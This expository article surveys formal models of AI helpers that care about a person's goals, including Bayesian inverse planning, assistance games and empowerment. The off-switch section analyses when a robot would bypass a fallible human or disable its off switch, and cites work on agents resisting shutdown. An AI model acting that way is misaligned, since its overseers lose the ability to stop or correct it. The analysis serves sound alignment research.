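# Formal models of caring about other agents' goals and wellbeing

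## What a care objective has to specify

A care objective is a quantity that an agent maximizes and that depends on how things go for another agent. Researchers in reinforcement learning, cognitive science and AI alignment have formulated care objectives under which an artificial agent acts for someone else's good. The agent with the objective is the helper, and the agent whose goals or wellbeing it concerns is the recipient. The helper is usually a robot or a program and the recipient a person, though much of the mathematics applies equally to two programs or two people.

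Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees*, found that 18-month-old children, who barely talk, readily help others reach their goals. In one task from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Study videos*, an adult tries to put magazines into a cabinet and bumps into its closed doors. Helping of this kind requires understanding the other person's goal and being motivated to help, and the formal models keep the two separate.

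Compassion is narrower than helping. As a working definition, it means noticing that someone is suffering and being moved to relieve it for that person's sake. Psychologists long lacked an agreed definition; *What is compassion and how can we measure it?* (2016) proposes one with five elements, which include feeling for the sufferer and tolerating the discomfort this brings. A machine can be very helpful without any of that, so we need separate criteria for judging whether a care objective captures compassion.

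### Agents, rewards and noisy choices

A person with her hands full of plates walks towards two closed cupboards, one on the left and one on the right. A robot standing nearby can open either.

The robot is an agent, meaning something that chooses actions. The state is the situation it faces: where the person is, which doors are open. Its actions are to open the left door, open the right door, or wait, and its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores an action in a state. Here the reward is 1 if the cupboard the person wants is open when she arrives, and 0 otherwise. (The number is bookkeeping, and implies nothing about whether the robot enjoys anything.)

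The robot seldom knows what will follow from an action, so it works with expected value, the average over possible outcomes with each weighted by its probability. If the chance that she wants the left cupboard is 70%, opening the left door has an expected value of 0.7, opening the right door 0.3, and doing nothing 0. For longer tasks the rewards add up over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of following a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s_0$ as

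$$V_{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0\right]$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expected value. The agent's task is to find the policy that makes this sum as large as possible. Many models also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a door opened now counts for more than a door opened in a minute.

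The person's choices need a model too, because many helpers learn what she wants by watching her. A perfectly rational person would always take the best option, and real people don't. The usual compromise is noisy-rational choice, or Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are more probable but not certain. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the formula:

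$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The probability of a choice $c$ grows with the exponential of its expected utility to the chooser. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose she wants the left cupboard, so walking left is worth 1 to her and walking right is worth 0. With $\beta = 0$ she picks at random. She goes left 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 95% with $\beta = 3$, and this approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows.

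This formula can be justified by assuming only that the person's expected reward falls short of the best possible by some amount $\epsilon$. Many patterns of choice fit that assumption. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proves that the one with maximum entropy, which builds in no further assumption about her, is the Boltzmann pattern, with a lower $\beta$ for a larger $\epsilon$. In the cupboard case, $\beta = 1$ corresponds to a shortfall of 0.27 and $\beta = 3$ to one of about 0.05.

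Boltzmann choice is still the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's comparisons between its outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that $\beta$ is usually fixed at one value for the overall noisiness of the feedback. The model's weakness is that human error is only partly noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring, all of which push choices in a consistent direction. If someone keeps missing the right-hand cupboard because it is behind a pillar, a Boltzmann model of their choices will indicate that they prefer the left one.

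### Goal, preference, ability and wellbeing

A helper might care about the recipient's current goal, her preferences, her ability to pursue goals, or her wellbeing. These are easy to confuse because, on an ordinary day, opening the kitchen door for her serves all four.

A goal is a condition a person is trying to bring about now. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) represents it as the set of world states in which the condition holds. Preferences are broader, because they rank outcomes, including many that the person isn't thinking about at the moment. King Midas's goal was that everything he touched should turn to gold, and reaching it deprived him of things he would have ranked far higher, such as being able to eat. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses the story as a warning against machines that follow instructions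 literally. A machine that correctly identifies someone's goal but pursues it with no regard for anything else is open to the same objection.

People's preferences are a poor guide to their wellbeing when they want what is bad for them. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, gives the example of a system that infers a compulsive gambler's wants from his behavior, supplies them, and so enables his gambling. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives a milder example, a user who prefers flattery to truth. Deprivation, like weakness of will, can make preferences a poor guide. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation, so a helper that satisfies their preferences can leave them as badly off as before.

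A person's ability is what she could achieve if she tried, across the range of goals she might have. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real use, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with the AI model Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, value judgments or actions, received positive ratings more often than the baseline. When a distortion had actually taken place, the rate of positive ratings stayed above the baseline for distorted pictures of reality but fell well below it for distorted judgments and actions. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and there is no record of how the same users would have rated a different reply. Still, a helper trained on such ratings could learn to please people at the expense of their ability to think and act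 for themselves.

A robot that opens every door for someone for years may serve each of her goals but leave her less able to manage alone. *Computational Principles of Caregiving* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) builds this concern into the objective by defining caring actions as those that maximize the recipient's utility at a future point when she has to act autonomously. This distinguishes care from plain helping. For elderly recipients, the emphasis shifts from building ability to preserving it. But ability is also distinct from wellbeing. In Christian's example, a parent who stops a child from pushing a metal object into an electrical socket removes an option but benefits the child.

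Wellbeing is the target with the strongest moral case and also the hardest to observe. An observer can often infer someone's goal from a few steps across a kitchen, but wellbeing has no such direct sign. Gabriel, who sees much to recommend wellbeing as a target, adds that it leaves open how to trade one person's interests against another's.

### The designer's decisions

The designer must first choose among these four quantities. They must then decide how to estimate it, how much weight to give it relative to the helper's own reward, whether to count the recipient's care for others as part of it, and whom to include.

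The main families of methods differ in what is valued, and in the kitchen they would have the robot do the following:

- With goal inference, the robot asks which cupboard would best explain the person's path, a method known as inverse planning. It then maximizes the probability that this cupboard is open when she arrives.
- In an assistance game, the person and the robot share one reward function that only the person knows. The robot maximizes the expected value of that shared reward given the evidence so far, which can mean waiting a moment to see where she turns.
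- With weighted rewards, the robot maximizes a sum of its own reward and hers, each multiplied by a weight. In active inference, a framework in which agents choose actions by minimizing a score called expected free energy (unwanted outcomes combined with unresolved uncertainty), it minimizes a weighted sum of its own score and hers.
- With empowerment, the robot maximizes the largest amount of information, in bits, that her actions can carry into future states. It needs no opinion about which cupboard she wants.
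- With goal-attainment power, the robot maximizes a measure of how many possible goals she could reach, and how reliably. It also ignores her actual goal, but it starts from a list of things a person might want.

Counting outcomes shows how the last two differ from the rest. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes she can bring about. If we count only where the plates end up, she has one outcome (0 bits) with both doors shut, because she can only keep holding them. She has two (1 bit) with one door open and three (about 1.6 bits) with both open. To maximize empowerment, the robot should open both doors if it can. If it has time for only one, left and right score the same, so empowerment gives it no reason to choose the cupboard she is obviously heading for. Goal-attainment power also ties if the two cupboards are the listed goals.

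They differ in what they ignore. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer an interface that gives broad influence over things that are irrelevant to every goal. For example, a foot pedal that switches the kitchen lights among eight colors would give the woman 3 bits of empowerment, more than both cupboards are worth, but she would still be holding the plates.

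All these quantities are proxies for something harder to write down. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes it. Christian retells a story in which the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and soon found her force-feeding him water. Gabriel points out that even when a proxy is almost right, its optimum can still be a disaster by the true standard.

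Estimation is hardest when the objective refers to what is in the person's mind, because any observed behavior is optimal for many reward functions. A person may be walking left because she wants the left cupboard, or because the floor on the right is wet. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by having the robot form no beliefs about anyone's actual goal. The robot still needs a set of possible goals and a model of how people behave given each one, so their approach also relies on assumptions about human psychology.

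The altruistic weight says how much the recipient's outcome counts relative to the helper's own. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, use a single number $\lambda$ between 0, purely selfish, and 1, purely altruistic. In terms of reward their blend is

$$(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{other}}$$

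Suppose the effort of opening a door lowers the robot's utility by 0.2, and opening the right door raises the person's by 1. If the robot is certain which door she wants, it helps whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.17. If it is only 70% sure, the threshold rises to about 0.22, so a robot with a poorer estimate of what she wants needs to care more before it acts. Other models put separate weights on self and other. Albarracin and colleagues show that when both weights are positive, this is equivalent to using a single $\lambda = w_{\text{other}}/(w_{\text{self}} + w_{\text{other}})$, and the overall size of the weights changes only how consistently the agent picks its best action. Separate weights can also be negative, and a negative weight on the other represents spite, where the agent counts the other's loss as a gain.

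Predicting a partner well does not replace this weight, $\lambda$. In their simulations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, agents that learned to predict their partner while $\lambda$ stayed at zero did not start cooperating. Even a positive weight may not amount to care. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, denies that caring is simply adding another's goals to one's own utilities. On her account, a carer recognizes that the other person's goals differ from her own and may even conflict with them, and helps the other get the resources to pursue them anyway.

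A care objective also has to specify whether to count the part of a person's utility that comes from caring about others. The woman may be putting the plates away for her brother, and may be happier when he is happy. A robot that values only her own share of the outcome ignores his wellbeing. A robot that values her total utility counts his wellbeing indirectly, and counts it twice if it also cares about him directly. If two agents each care about the other's total utility, each total depends on the other, so the designer has to make sure that the definition yields a number.

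Finally, a care objective has to specify whose goals and wellbeing count. A robot that opens a cupboard door for one person can hit another with it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call such people bystanders and describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, making it hard for the rest of the team to meet. This can happen without ill intent because the assistant's objective doesn't include the team's lost flexibility. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls for at least some limits on what users can get AI systems to do to other people, but leaves open how far developers should go in counting non-users' goals and wellbeing. Gabriel extends the question to people not yet born and to animals.

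With several recipients, the designer also needs a rule for combining their individual scores into a total. Heitzig and Potham choose one under which moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total. Human care offers little guidance here because it is partial from the start. Gopnik warns that intense devotion to one's own people can turn into indifference, or even hostility, towards everyone else.

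## Inferring another agent's goal from its actions

A helper built to serve someone's current goal must first work out what that goal is. Inverse planning does this by using a model of how agents choose actions to reach their goals to infer which goal best explains the actions observed. The cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) as an account of how people make sense of each other's behavior. They tested it at length in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

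### Bayes' rule over a list of goals

The observer starts from a list of candidate goals and gives each a prior, the probability it had before the person moved. A model of planning then supplies the likelihood, which is the probability that someone with that goal would have acted as this person did. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each goal $g$ and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

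$$P(g \mid a_{1:n}) = \frac{P(g)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, g')}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the state in which the person took it. The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal given everything the observer has seen.

The woman with the plates may be heading for the left cupboard (goal A) or the right one (goal B). The robot has no reason to favor either, so each has a prior of 0.5. In this example, each step she takes goes left with probability 0.8 if she wants A and 0.3 if she wants B (the 0.3 allows for detours and carelessness).

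| Steps to the left | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.727 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.877 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.027 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.4096 | 0.0081 | 0.981 |

Each step to the left multiplies the odds on A by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The prior matters most early on. If the robot knew that she uses the right cupboard nine times out of ten, two steps to the left would raise the probability of A only to 0.44, and four steps to 0.85. The robot can also use the posterior to predict her next step. With equal priors, after four steps to the left, the chance that the fifth is also to the left is 0.981 × 0.8 + 0.019 × 0.3, or about 0.79.

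Baker and colleagues derived their likelihoods from a model of noisy-rational choice in which every move carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal. An observer with this model can interpret behavior in a new room without a large record of what people did there before.

In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot travel through simple mazes with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. If the dot went around a wall with a gap, viewers rated a goal less likely if the dot could have reached it faster through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path didn't lower that goal's rating. The best model allowed the goal to change along the way, and its predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. But a crude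 rule that considered only the latest movement reached 0.96, so the full calculation added little in most of these mazes. Its advantage came from a few cases in which the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path wasn't.

These correlations measure agreement with human guesses, and people don't always do the full calculation. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) gave 47 adults a task with many possible routes to each goal. Full inverse planning correlated with the participants' judgments at 0.765, while a model in which observers favor plans that are easy to predict reached 0.916.

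### People who plan badly

Someone carrying plates in both hands may notice only when she reaches a closed cupboard that she can't open it. A good planner would have put the plates down first. An observer who models people as good planners who occasionally slip can therefore take her approach as evidence that she doesn't want to put the plates away, just when she could use help with the door.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the imperfection into the planning itself. Their model agent searches ahead until it has used up a limited budget, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The observer doesn't know which partial plan $p_t$ the agent has in mind at each moment, so it sums over the possibilities. Without the terms for noisy observation and for chance in the environment, the posterior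 is

$$P(g \mid a_{1:n}) \propto P(g) \sum_{p_{1:n}} \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, p_t)\, P(p_t \mid s_t, p_{t-1}, g)$$

This sum is too large to compute exactly. The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, therefore keeps a limited set of hypotheses, each a goal paired with a partial plan. When the person acts, it extends any hypothesized plan that has run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit what happened. It can drop implausible hypotheses and later bring back a goal it dropped too early. Because it extends plans only as needed, it doesn't have to solve the whole task for every goal in advance. In a maze puzzle with locked doors and three possible goals, the algorithm averaged 0.86 seconds per step and ranked the true goal first 74% of the time. A standard Bayesian method that tries to compute a complete policy for each goal averaged 154 seconds and did no better than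 chance.

A year later, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended this model to cover three kinds of mistake: people confuse their goal with a similar one, plan too few steps ahead, or do something they didn't intend. They tested it against human observers in two settings.

In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 animations of a character trying to reach one of three gems in a maze, where each key opens only one door. In one animation, the character uses a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the other two keys, and gets stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, viewers recognized that the character wanted the red gem, and the full model gave that gem a high probability. A Boltzmann model, in which the character's only flaw is random noise in its choice of actions, shifted towards the yellow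 gem because that was the only one still reachable without a key. Across the 16 animations, the full model's inferences correlated with human judgments at 0.87.

In the second, 27 people watched a character stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", viewers and the full model inferred "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves from there. The full model's correlation was 0.86. But models with plain action noise did as well or slightly better on simple slips and on bad plans that took only a move or two to undo. Modeling bad planning explicitly helps mainly when a mistake lasts long or can't be undone.

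### Inferring beliefs, and using language models

All these observers assume that the person can see everything that matters. Suppose instead there is an even chance that a pillar hides the right cupboard from the woman. If it does, she will walk left with probability 0.8 per step even if the right cupboard would suit her better. An observer who ignores the pillar still gives the left cupboard a probability of 0.981 after four steps. One who infers her goal and her beliefs together gives it only 0.66. Further steps barely change this, because she would tend to walk left whether she preferred the left cupboard or didn't know about the right one.

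Joint inference needs lists of possible beliefs and goals, which researchers used to write by hand for each setting. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write these lists and the rules of the environment from a description of the scene, then used a conventional Bayesian engine for the inference. In one test, a student who cannot see all of the food trucks on a campus walks across it to choose one, and the observer judges what the student believes and wants. The system's judgments correlated with those of human viewers at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for wants. When the language model also did the inference, using the same written model of the scene, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19. OpenAI's o3, working directly from the images and text, reached 0.52 and 0.45. On several maze tasks o3 matched the hybrid system,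 and all of these language models are far behind current ones, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what today's models can do alone.

Other projects divide the work differently. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about the person's mental states, discards spurious ones and estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also computes a posterior over goals and beliefs, using a language model to estimate how probable each action was. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot builds something with a person whose target it doesn't know. A language model predicts what the person would do for each possible target. In a second query, it compares the predictions with what the person did.

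*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from using a language model alone to infer goals. In one block-stacking example, the model correctly identified the goal that matched three observed moves. In another, it saw a single move and assigned every candidate goal the same likelihood. Equal likelihoods leave the prior unchanged, so a helper would have learned nothing about the goal from watching that move.

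Inverse planning has also been applied to more than one agent. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) treats actions as something two people do jointly, so it can also infer the relationship between them. Its probabilistic model has a fixed structure, and a language model fills in the parts that depend on the situation.

### When the true goal is missing from the list

A posterior compares the listed goals only with one another. Suppose the woman is heading for a table just past the left cupboard, and each of her steps has probability 0.9 given that goal. If the table is on the list and all the goals have equal priors, then after four steps the table has probability 0.61 and the left cupboard 0.38. If the designer forgot the table, the left cupboard is back at 0.981, and the designer cannot tell from that number that a goal is missing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge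 that they considered only finite sets of goals, although the goals people pursue are easily infinite in number.

When the possible goals aren't listed in advance, the usual approach is to generate candidates during the interaction. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that starts without a list of recipes. A language model proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done so far, scores them, and adds or removes candidates as the person continues. In 967 simulated sessions, the robot's top guess was right 57.5% of the time, hardly better than the 56.7% of the best alternative method. But the true dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, compared with 90%, and it made about 5 mistakes per session, while the alternatives made 11 to 13. Letting it ask questions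 raised the accuracy of its top guess to between 75% and 79%.

So a language model can keep the true goal among the candidates without a fixed list of goals, at least for familiar recipes. However, the simulated cooks' goals were easy to infer because each cook made one of 30 dishes, never made a mistake and never switched dishes.

A more radical reply is to replace the list with an open-ended space of computer programs. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers programs that can express subgoals and the order in which someone pursues them. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model proposes programs that reproduce a person's behavior directly, including habits and conventions, and Bayesian inference then weighs them against what the person did. This removes the need for a separate planner, but a program may predict that the woman will turn left without representing what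 she wants there, which a helper needs to know.

### Why behavior alone cannot identify a goal

Once a model allows subgoals, any behavior fits infinitely many goals, as Baker and colleagues observe, because a long enough string of subgoals can match any path. Their models therefore give subgoals a low prior probability, so the observer infers a simple goal unless the path strongly suggests otherwise. This preference for simplicity works when the observer knows roughly how the person plans, but according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, it fails when the person's rationality is also unknown.

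"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her planner, meaning whatever turns that reward into behavior, biases included. The pair explains her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. A planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$ satisfies this equation for any $R$, so every reward function is compatible with everything she does. Watching her for longer or in more places doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who can predict her perfectly.

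Several stories therefore fit the woman's walk to the left:

- She wants the left cupboard and plans sensibly.
- She wants the right cupboard and reliably chooses the worse option. Formally, define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, because the two minus signs cancel.
- She wants nothing, and walking left is simply what she does.

In the worked example, the second story means swapping 0.8 and 0.3, so after four steps to the left, the right cupboard rather than the left one has a posterior of 0.981.

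Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's actions may not identify their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, a goal and a way of choosing actions, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They prove that in any reasonable programming language, the reversed explanation, in which the person has the opposite goal and acts against it, is about as short as the true one because it only adds minus signs. The explanation in which the person wants nothing is close to the shortest possible. They also conjecture that a realistic explanation is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. They support this with examples, such as irrelevant numbers affecting what people will pay for some goods more than others. Even without this conjecture, simplicity would fail to distinguish a person's goals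 from their exact opposite, which is a serious problem for an agent trying to help.

Their own answer is to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they constantly judge each other's goals and often agree. In the mazes of Ying and colleagues, ratings from one half of the participants correlated with ratings from the other half at 0.73 to 0.80. Inverse planning builds in such assumptions. It assumes noisy-rational choice, which rules out the woman who always picks the worse cupboard, and a list of goals that doesn't include wanting nothing.

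This is a good practical answer, but it means that part of what a helper seems to learn about someone comes from its designer, and the helper can't check that part however long it watches the person. People also don't all share the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

### Confident errors from a wrong model of the person

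When the model of the person is wrong, more evidence can make the inference worse. In the pillar example, an observer who overlooks the pillar assigns the left cupboard a probability above 0.9999 after ten steps to the left, when the correct probability is still about 0.67. Waiting for high confidence before acting does not protect a robot from this error, because its confidence rises with every step.

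Defenders reply that inference can still work when the model is only roughly right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their algorithm on behavior it wasn't designed for. Three quarters of the way through a task, the algorithm ranked the true goal first in 73% of maze puzzles and 87% of block-stacking tasks when simulated agents planned as it assumed. With sequences from five human volunteers, the figures were 79% and 73%. In the worst mismatch, accuracy fell to 43% for agents that planned their stacking with a cruder rule of thumb, partly because those agents behaved so erratically.

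These results are encouraging about ordinary human sloppiness, though there were only five volunteers. None of the tests involved a person who couldn't see part of the scene. Errors of that kind call for the other remedy, building the suspected limitation into the model, as joint inference does with beliefs. This works only for limitations that a person or a language model has identified.

### Inference without care

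Inferring an agent's goal more accurately makes an observer better at helping or hindering the agent, and Bayes' rule doesn't depend on the observer's motives. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.981 to the woman wanting the left cupboard can open it for her, but a rival with the same posterior can hold it shut.

People readily infer others' goals for purely selfish ends. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a treasure-hunt game in which players could accept a small penalty to watch an expert who knew where to find the magic amulets that open barriers. Players had their own treasure to reach and gained nothing if the expert succeeded. A model that infers the expert's goal and beliefs, and watches only as long as watching saves the player effort, correlated with human behavior at 0.83. Players soon stopped watching when the expert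 turned towards a treasure they had no use for.

In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test cases, an intruder attacks computer servers and the observer has to infer which of 20 sets of attacks it intends. Halfway through the intrusion, the algorithm ranked the right set first 87% of the time. A security team would want that information to thwart the intruder. The researchers also warn that governments, militaries and the security industry will probably adopt mature versions of the technology for surveillance and manipulation.

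An observer can use inverse planning to judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another, but inverse planning doesn't give the observer a motive of its own. To make the observer a helper, a designer must add an objective that scores the observed agent's success above its failure, and a rule for acting while the observer is still uncertain about that agent's goal.

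## Helping while unsure of the goal

After the woman has taken three steps to the left, the robot gives the left cupboard a probability of 0.95. Whether it should open that door now depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether it can learn more first. In an assistance game, the person and the robot share a reward that only the person knows, so the robot's objective takes both considerations into account. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined this kind of game. Fern and colleagues had already studied machines that help with a hidden goal, but they treated the person as part of the machine's environment. In an assistance game, the person is also a player and can adapt her behavior to the robot.

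### One reward, known only to the person

At each step $t$, both players see the state $s_t$ and choose actions, $a^H_t$ for the human and $a^R_t$ for the robot. Both then receive the reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$. The parameter $\theta$ stands for what the person wants, such as the left cupboard. She knows it from the start, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. The best pair of policies maximizes

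$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The robot's objective stays the same throughout, and only its belief about $\theta$ changes, for example through inverse planning. This avoids an odd result of simply copying a person's reward function: a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning would end up wanting coffee. In an assistance game, it wants her to have coffee.

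Because the person and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach it what she values. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If she does the same here, a robot that assumes she is ignoring its presence learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

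The robot needs to remember only its current belief about $\theta$, so finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information. Such problems still take a lot of computation to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation needed for an exact solution by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

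### Acting, asking and waiting

Suppose opening the right door is worth 10 to the woman, opening the wrong one costs her 20, and answering a question costs her 1. If the robot gives the left cupboard probability $p$, opening the left door has an expected value of

$$10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20$$

If she answers truthfully, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Acting immediately is better than asking only when $30p - 20 > 9$, that is, when $p$ exceeds about 0.967.

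| Steps to the left | Probability of left | Value of opening left now | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −5.0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.877 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 9.4 | 9 |

A robot that has seen two or three steps should therefore ask, and one that has seen four should act. A robot that couldn't ask would compare opening the left door with doing nothing, which is worth 0, so it would open the door after a single step, with a 27% chance of being wrong.

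The robot can also keep watching. After three steps, the chance that the next one also goes left is 0.775. If it does, the robot passes the threshold, and if not, the robot can still ask. Watching one more step is therefore worth 0.775 × 9.42 + 0.225 × 9 = 9.32, before counting the delay. The robot should watch if the delay reduces the value to her by less than 0.32, and ask if the reduction is larger. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same tension in a simulated building task, where a helper can do little if it infers the goal late, and can incur a large penalty if it commits early to the wrong one.

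Asking is most useful before actions that are hard to undo. When a wrong guess is easy to correct, acting without asking can be better. Suppose she can say "the other one" after a wrong guess, and the mistake and its correction together reduce her payoff by 2. Acting is then worth $10p + 8(1-p)$, or $8 + 2p$, which is more than asking is worth whenever $p$ is above one half.

### The off-switch argument

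Uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyzed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action whose utility $U$ to the person it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. A rational person allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot's gain from waiting is

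$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

$\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. After three steps in the kitchen, waiting for approval is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and opening the door at once is worth 8.5, so $\Delta$ is 1.0. This version ignores any downside to interrupting her. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for her, and her decision to stop it would be evidence that the action was bad for her, so it doesn't need an instinct to obey.

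The argument requires the robot to be uncertain. In the kitchen, $\Delta$ falls to 0.39 after four steps and to about 0.001 after ten. It also requires her decisions to follow her interests closely enough. Suppose she mistakenly stops 5% of good openings and lets 5% of bad ones through. After three steps, waiting is still worth more than acting (9.0 against 8.5), but after four it is worth slightly less (9.3 against 9.4), so the robot should bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

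When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the trade-off has an exact form:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi_H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to the action's value to her. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

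In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding artificial uncertainty to make it always defer made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The third condition is that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. Later models confirm that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but that with a less rational person, the robot disables it unless the robot is uncertain. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even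 a well-aligned agent to resist shutdown.

### Systems that help under uncertainty

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, in a version of the block-building game Minecraft with a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player adds 1 point, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

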